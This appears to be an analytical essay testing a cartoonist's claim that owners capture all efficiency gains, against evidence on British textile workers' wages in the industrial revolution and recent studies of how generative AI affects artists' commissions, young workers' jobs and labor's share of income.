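Cotton workers saw early on that it mattered who owned the machines. In 1780 a parliamentary committee reported a complaint from spinners that jennies, small spinning machines that fit in a cottage, were "in the Hands of the Poor", while the patent machines in factories were mostly "in the Hands of the Rich". Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) quote the report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, an account of how machines affected British textile workers.

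Factory spinning did workers little lasting harm at first. It made yarn so cheap that there was plenty of well-paid work weaving it by hand, and many former spinners became weavers. Then factory owners mechanized weaving too. A handloom weaver's average pay fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while factory workers' pay stayed at around 120. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labor". Two years later, he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind.

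The power loom explains only part of this fall. In 1813 Britain had only about 2,400 power looms and 212,000 handloom weavers, and the early power looms were hardly faster than a handloom. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up, so the good years had drawn in many people. The power loom made a bad situation hopeless in the 1820s, when one boy with two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home.

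The weavers are also an awkward case for Mohler because many of them weren't ordinary employees. They worked at home on looms they owned or rented and sold cloth rather than their time, but owning a loom didn't help them once someone else had a better machine.

The best-known figures for the whole economy come from Allen (2009), *Engels' pause*. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent, but the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. Workers' share of national income fell from about 60 percent to about half by the middle of the nineteenth century, while the share going to profits doubled. Allen's explanation is close to Mohler's paragraph about Smith. New technology needed a lot of capital, which made capital scarce and profits high. Capitalists saved and invested much of their profit, and once there was enough capital, wages began to rise with output.

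Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the size of the gap. Using newer estimates, he finds that output per worker rose by 43.9 percent between 1770 and 1840 and real earnings by 27.1 percent. He puts labor's share at 61 percent in 1770 and 60.2 percent in 1860, with a dip around 1800. Profits did grow, but at landowners' expense, almost exactly as the dragon in Mohler's caption proposes. Profits rose from 17.2 to 31.3 percent of national income, while landowners' share fell from 21.8 to 8.5 percent.

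Allen and Crafts disagree partly because they adjusted wages for different prices. Allen used the prices of what workers bought, and Crafts used the prices of what the country produced, which is the better method for measuring how national income was divided. But Allen also found a smaller fall in labor's share, from 50 to 45 percent between 1801 and 1841, without adjusting for prices. On either account, "all efficiency gains go to the owners" overstates what happened to the average worker. The claim is much closer to the truth for weavers and threshers, and Crafts himself calls the effect on some workers devastating.

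### Gains without a change of owner

By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent between 1840 and 1900, while private owners still held the factories. So owners do not always keep all the gains from higher output.

Acemoglu and Johnson give two reasons for the change. First, railways, heavy industry and modern factories created new tasks, such as design, repair and clerical work, so employers needed more workers. Second, workers gained power. Before 1832, fewer than one man in ten could vote, and the law had long kept workers from bargaining together. Later in the century, more men could vote, and unions could negotiate over pay and conditions.

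Suppose, in the threshing example, that the farmer owns the machine but a union makes him keep all ten threshers for 30 hours a week at 6 shillings and sixpence each. He pays 65 shillings in wages and 20 for the machine, so he still saves 15. The threshers earn 2.6 pence an hour instead of 2. Through bargaining, they have won half of the gain without owning the machine. They can keep it only if the farmer can't easily replace them, which is why Marx's reserve army matters.

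How much unions and votes contributed is unclear, because Allen's model produces the rise in wages from investment alone. But the long-run record still refutes Mohler's claim as a general rule about capitalism. It is consistent with a weaker claim, that the owner receives the gain first and workers get a share when labor is scarce or when workers have the power to demand one. Workers may also wait decades for that share. A laborer who started work at 15 in 1790 was 65 by the time wages began to keep up with output. Mohler could add that workers can lose a share won by bargaining, as many less educated Americans have since 1980.

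Acemoglu and Johnson want societies to steer technology toward machines that give people new things to do. According to MIT Sloan's *Who benefits from AI?*, they have made a comic in which a historian discusses this with her AI assistant over 20 pages.

This remedy depends on people doing some tasks better or more cheaply than machines. Ricardo wrote in an 1821 letter that if machinery could do all the work that labor then did, "there would be no demand for labor". If AI came close to that, employers would have no reason to fear a strike, and the wage gains of the later nineteenth century would be a poor guide to future wages. People without property could still vote to tax the machines' owners. Otherwise they would need to own a share of the machines, and Mohler's question about ownership would matter far more than it did for the threshers.

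## What AI has done so far to artists' work, jobs and wages

Mohler writes in the note to comic 540 that owners are taking all the gains from efficiency "right now with AI", but offers no data. The claim is easier to test in three parts: that artists and writers are losing work to generative AI, that workers in general are losing jobs to it, and that all the gains are going to owners. Mohler doesn't mention artists in that note, but AI companies sell a substitute for some of what artists make, so artists are an obvious group to check first.

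### Freelance commissions

Changes in demand appear early on freelance platforms, where clients hire by the job and can stop whenever they like. In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) studied job posts on a leading global platform. The image generators DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion came out between July and September 2022. Over the following year, posts for graphic design and 3D modeling fell by 17 percent relative to posts for data entry, audio and video work, which the researchers expected AI to affect less. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding fell by 21 percent relative to the same group.

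In a 2024 draft covering 1.2 million job posts by about 540,000 employers, Demirci and colleagues estimated that posts fell 30 percent for writing, 18 percent for graphic design and 16 percent for 3D modeling, relative to comparison jobs. The two groups had moved in parallel before the AI tools came out, which is a good reason to attribute the gap to AI. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the comparison, because posts fell in every category. By the draft's averages, graphic design posts fell roughly 30 percent and data entry posts roughly 22 percent, so the drop in design work relative to data entry alone is nearer 10 percent than 18. AI may have taken over some data entry too, however, which would make its effect on designers look smaller than it was.

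Pay per job can rise even as the number of jobs falls. Among employers who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release, maximum budgets for writing and coding jobs rose by 5.7 percent relative to the comparison group, and the number of freelancers bidding on each job rose by 8.6 percent. If clients pay what they budget, 21 percent fewer jobs at 5.7 percent more each would reduce total pay by about a sixth. Freelancers' average income would also fall by about a sixth if the same number of them shared that total.

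In a study of Upwork that they describe for Brookings, Hui and colleagues found that image generators significantly reduced both the employment and earnings of freelance artists, according to a summary in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). Highly rated freelancers suffered too, though *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that the effect on them was not always statistically significant.

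Generative AI may have affected comic artists less than illustrators. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art, before and after the launch of a prominent image generator. Among artists who did not adopt AI as a main tool, illustrators posted significantly less and received fewer bookmarks. The drop in posts was largest for illustrators who drew characters that AI users also favored, such as Pokémon. Comic artists cut back less, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the need to keep a style consistent from one panel to the next. This will protect cartoonists only until image generators can do the same.

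### What artists say about their income

The Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members and other authors in January 2024 and got 787 replies. According to Theatrefullstop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators*, 26 percent of the illustrators had lost work to generative AI, and 37 percent said it had reduced the value of their income. The second figure is higher, so some illustrators who had not lost work must have been earning less.

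In January 2026, a report by several British creators' groups, covered by Publishers Weekly, repeated the same two percentages. The Stage notes that the report compiles surveys from 2023 to 2025, and the illustrators' figures exactly match those from January 2024, so they are not a new measurement.

Newer surveys give very different numbers:

| Survey | Who replied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* | 378 professional visual artists, mostly in North America and Europe | 54% say AI has lowered their income; 90% say it has reduced their income opportunities |
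| Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026* | About 403 illustrators | About 60% say AI has affected their work or income in the past year; 12% say it hasn't |
| Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* | About 300 Japanese visual creators | 22% say AI has lowered their income in the past year |
| University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* | 258 published British novelists | 39% say AI has already hurt their income |

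Much of the difference between the surveys' results is probably due to who answered them. Jiang, who is also an illustrator, recruited largely through online artist communities and told people that the survey was about effects on the workplace. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this could attract people with strong complaints, and 99 percent of their respondents disliked generative AI. None of the surveys has a comparison group, and an illustrator who has had a slow year can't easily tell whether a client used Midjourney or ran out of money. Creative Boom makes the same point about its own results. In its survey, 42 percent of illustrators had raised their rates in the past year.

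National statistics suggest less disruption. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis compared American artistic occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Composers and music directors score about 0.70 and dancers 0.04. Through 2024, earnings in the more exposed occupations did about as well as in the others, though employment growth was somewhat weaker in 2023. In census data, which include freelancers, artists in exposed occupations earned modestly more and worked longer hours in 2023. The longer hours continued in 2024, but the earnings gain faded. These artists may therefore have earned less per hour, though Makridis does not draw that conclusion. Because the scale measures exposure to text generators, it is a poor guide to how image generators such as Midjourney affect illustrators.

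These results are compatible if the losses fall mainly on people who do small, quick jobs. A 2025 survey of illustrators reported by The Daily Cartoonist (2025) suggests they do. It found that median earnings in the United States and Britain were rising for full-time illustrators and falling for part-timers. Some of the rise may reflect who responded, since illustrators who give up don't answer the next survey. But nobody has found a general collapse in artists' pay, which would be hard to miss.

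### Artists who use the tools

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing human work, and 13 did both. Mostafizur Rahman, a 25-year-old graphic designer, said a logo used to take three to five days and AI can now make one in 15 minutes at most. He said many people were losing their jobs as a result.

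Most of the saving is likely to go to these freelancers' clients. The freelancers control their own tools, or at least pay for their own subscriptions, but like the threshers who own a machine, they have to compete on price.

Employees who produce more with AI can end up no better off. A Chinese digital painter interviewed for *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) could make three pictures a day with AI, but said "my salary has barely changed". This is one person's account, but it matches what Mohler describes.

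*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that books with AI-written text have depressed sales of books by human authors, while some individual producers of AI books have grossed more than a million dollars. Readers may also have gained from lower prices and more choice. Mohler's account of workers and owners leaves out people who gain from AI without owning an AI company.

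### Jobs in general

The best evidence that AI is hurting workers outside the arts concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed in the most exposed 40 percent of the ranking fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the remaining occupations grew by about 10 percent. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations therefore fell by about 19 percent relative to the rest.

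Young people's employment fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they laid off more, and base pay hardly changed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising where people use it to help with the task. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Total employment at the firms they followed rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

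Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it predates ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys. But it has kept widening since interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that chatbots had almost no effect on workers' earnings or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including journalists, software developers and office clerks, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't. By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2 percent in either direction.

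The results differ partly because the American data run 18 months longer, and AI systems improved enormously in those months. The studies also compare different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, whether or not a given employer uses AI, while Humlum and Vestergaard compare people and workplaces that took up chatbots with those that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed Danish occupations, but it was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, so they conclude that adoption wasn't causing it.

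That conclusion is reasonable, but it could be wrong. If a design studio refuses to use AI and loses its clients to a studio that does, the jobs disappear at the studio without AI, and comparing the two would make AI look good for employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this kind of problem, and also point out that a firm may hire less now because it expects to use AI later. The Danish study is strong evidence that chatbots had not cut employees' pay or hours by the end of 2024. It is much weaker evidence about freelance illustrators, who weren't among the 11 occupations and who can lose a commission because a client has started using AI.

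Even the Danish results offer some support for Mohler. Pay did not rise for workers who used chatbots daily and reported large productivity gains. Earnings of chatbot users who switched occupations grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few switched to raise the average.

### Where the gains have gone

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits took a record share. Meanwhile, output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier,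 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

If Mohler's claim is right, labor's share of income should fall, because workers get a smaller part of a larger total when output per hour rises and hourly pay doesn't keep up. Using invented figures for the year before, suppose income grows from 100 to 102 while labor's share falls from 50.5 to 49.6 percent. Total pay then rises only from 50.5 to 50.6 and about 95 percent of the gain goes to somebody else, so Mohler's "all" can be nearly right for a single year.

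Owners can't have taken all the economic growth over the long term. American output has grown more than tenfold since 1929, and workers still receive about half of all income. If owners had taken all of that growth, workers' share would have fallen from half to less than a twentieth.

The other half includes profits, but also certain taxes, the cost of replacing worn-out equipment and the income of the self-employed, so a freelance illustrator's earnings count there and not in the 49.6 percent. It leaves out rises in the value of shares, and in that respect the figures understate what owners have gained. When investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, its owners became much richer on paper, but the increase added nothing to that year's national income.

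None of this shows that AI is responsible. Another official measure of labor's share, which covers nonfarm businesses, peaked at 66.2 percent in 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. It reached 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Most of the fall therefore came before ChatGPT was released. The economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, that the recent productivity gains also predate AI. The socialist magazine Jacobin, in *Profits Are Soaring. Workers’ Share of Income Is Sinking* (2026), blames decades of declining worker power. That explanation fits Mohler's politics, but it means the decline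 began long before generative AI.

### Mohler's place in the debate

The writer Naomi Klein made a similar argument in 2023, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. She wrote that AI would not free working people to become philosophers and artists, because "we live under capitalism". She expected them to face ruin, "with actual artists among the first to fall". The freelance studies partly support her prediction, but the wage statistics so far show nothing as severe as the "abyss" she said awaits these workers.

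AI company leaders tend to promise abundance, and some also predict a painful transition. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in a 2021 essay, "Moore's Law for Everything", that AI would create enough wealth to give everyone a good life if governments taxed companies and land and shared out the proceeds. Humlum and Vestergaard note that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Mohler agrees with Altman that the machines could make everyone better off, but disagrees with him over whether private companies can own them in the meantime.

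In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative but expect the pace of its effects to depend more on people and organizations than on the technology's abilities. They want to reform institutions in time. A slow pace would explain why Danish wages stay flat even though AI can be very capable. It would also give workers time to bargain, but that matters less to Mohler's argument than who owns the machines when the changes arrive.

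### Four remedies for one illustrator

An illustrator may lose her main client when it starts generating its book covers with AI. A union contract could help if she were on staff. The contract that ended the Writers Guild of America's 2023 strike stopped studios from crediting AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of performers. These terms regulated how employers used AI but did not change ownership. However, only 43 of the 378 artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey belonged to a union, and American antitrust law generally keeps freelancers from setting prices together.

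A universal income would reach her whether or not she had an employer. At $1,000 a month it would pay a good part of her rent, and she could keep drawing without the client, though she would have no say over the models. Paying it to all American adults would cost roughly $3 trillion a year, more than twice what investors think OpenAI is worth, so the money would have to come from taxes on much more than AI companies.

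Public stakes in AI companies would give her a share of the profits and, depending on the terms, a vote. If the American public owned all of OpenAI at today's prices, each person's part would be worth about $3,700, and a 4 percent return would come to about $150 a year. That is less than the median day rate among British illustrators in Creative Boom's survey, which was £350. Public stakes would replace her income only if AI companies became a far larger part of the economy, which their leaders expect.

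Common ownership of the models, which fits Mohler's argument best, would not bring back an artist's lost commission. Her client could still generate the cover, and might be more likely to if the model were free. She would gain a say in whether the model trains on her drawings and credits her for them. Her ability to pay the rent would depend on what else people owned in common. Kropotkin wanted to include food, housing and clothing, in which case she would still have these basic needs met after losing the job.
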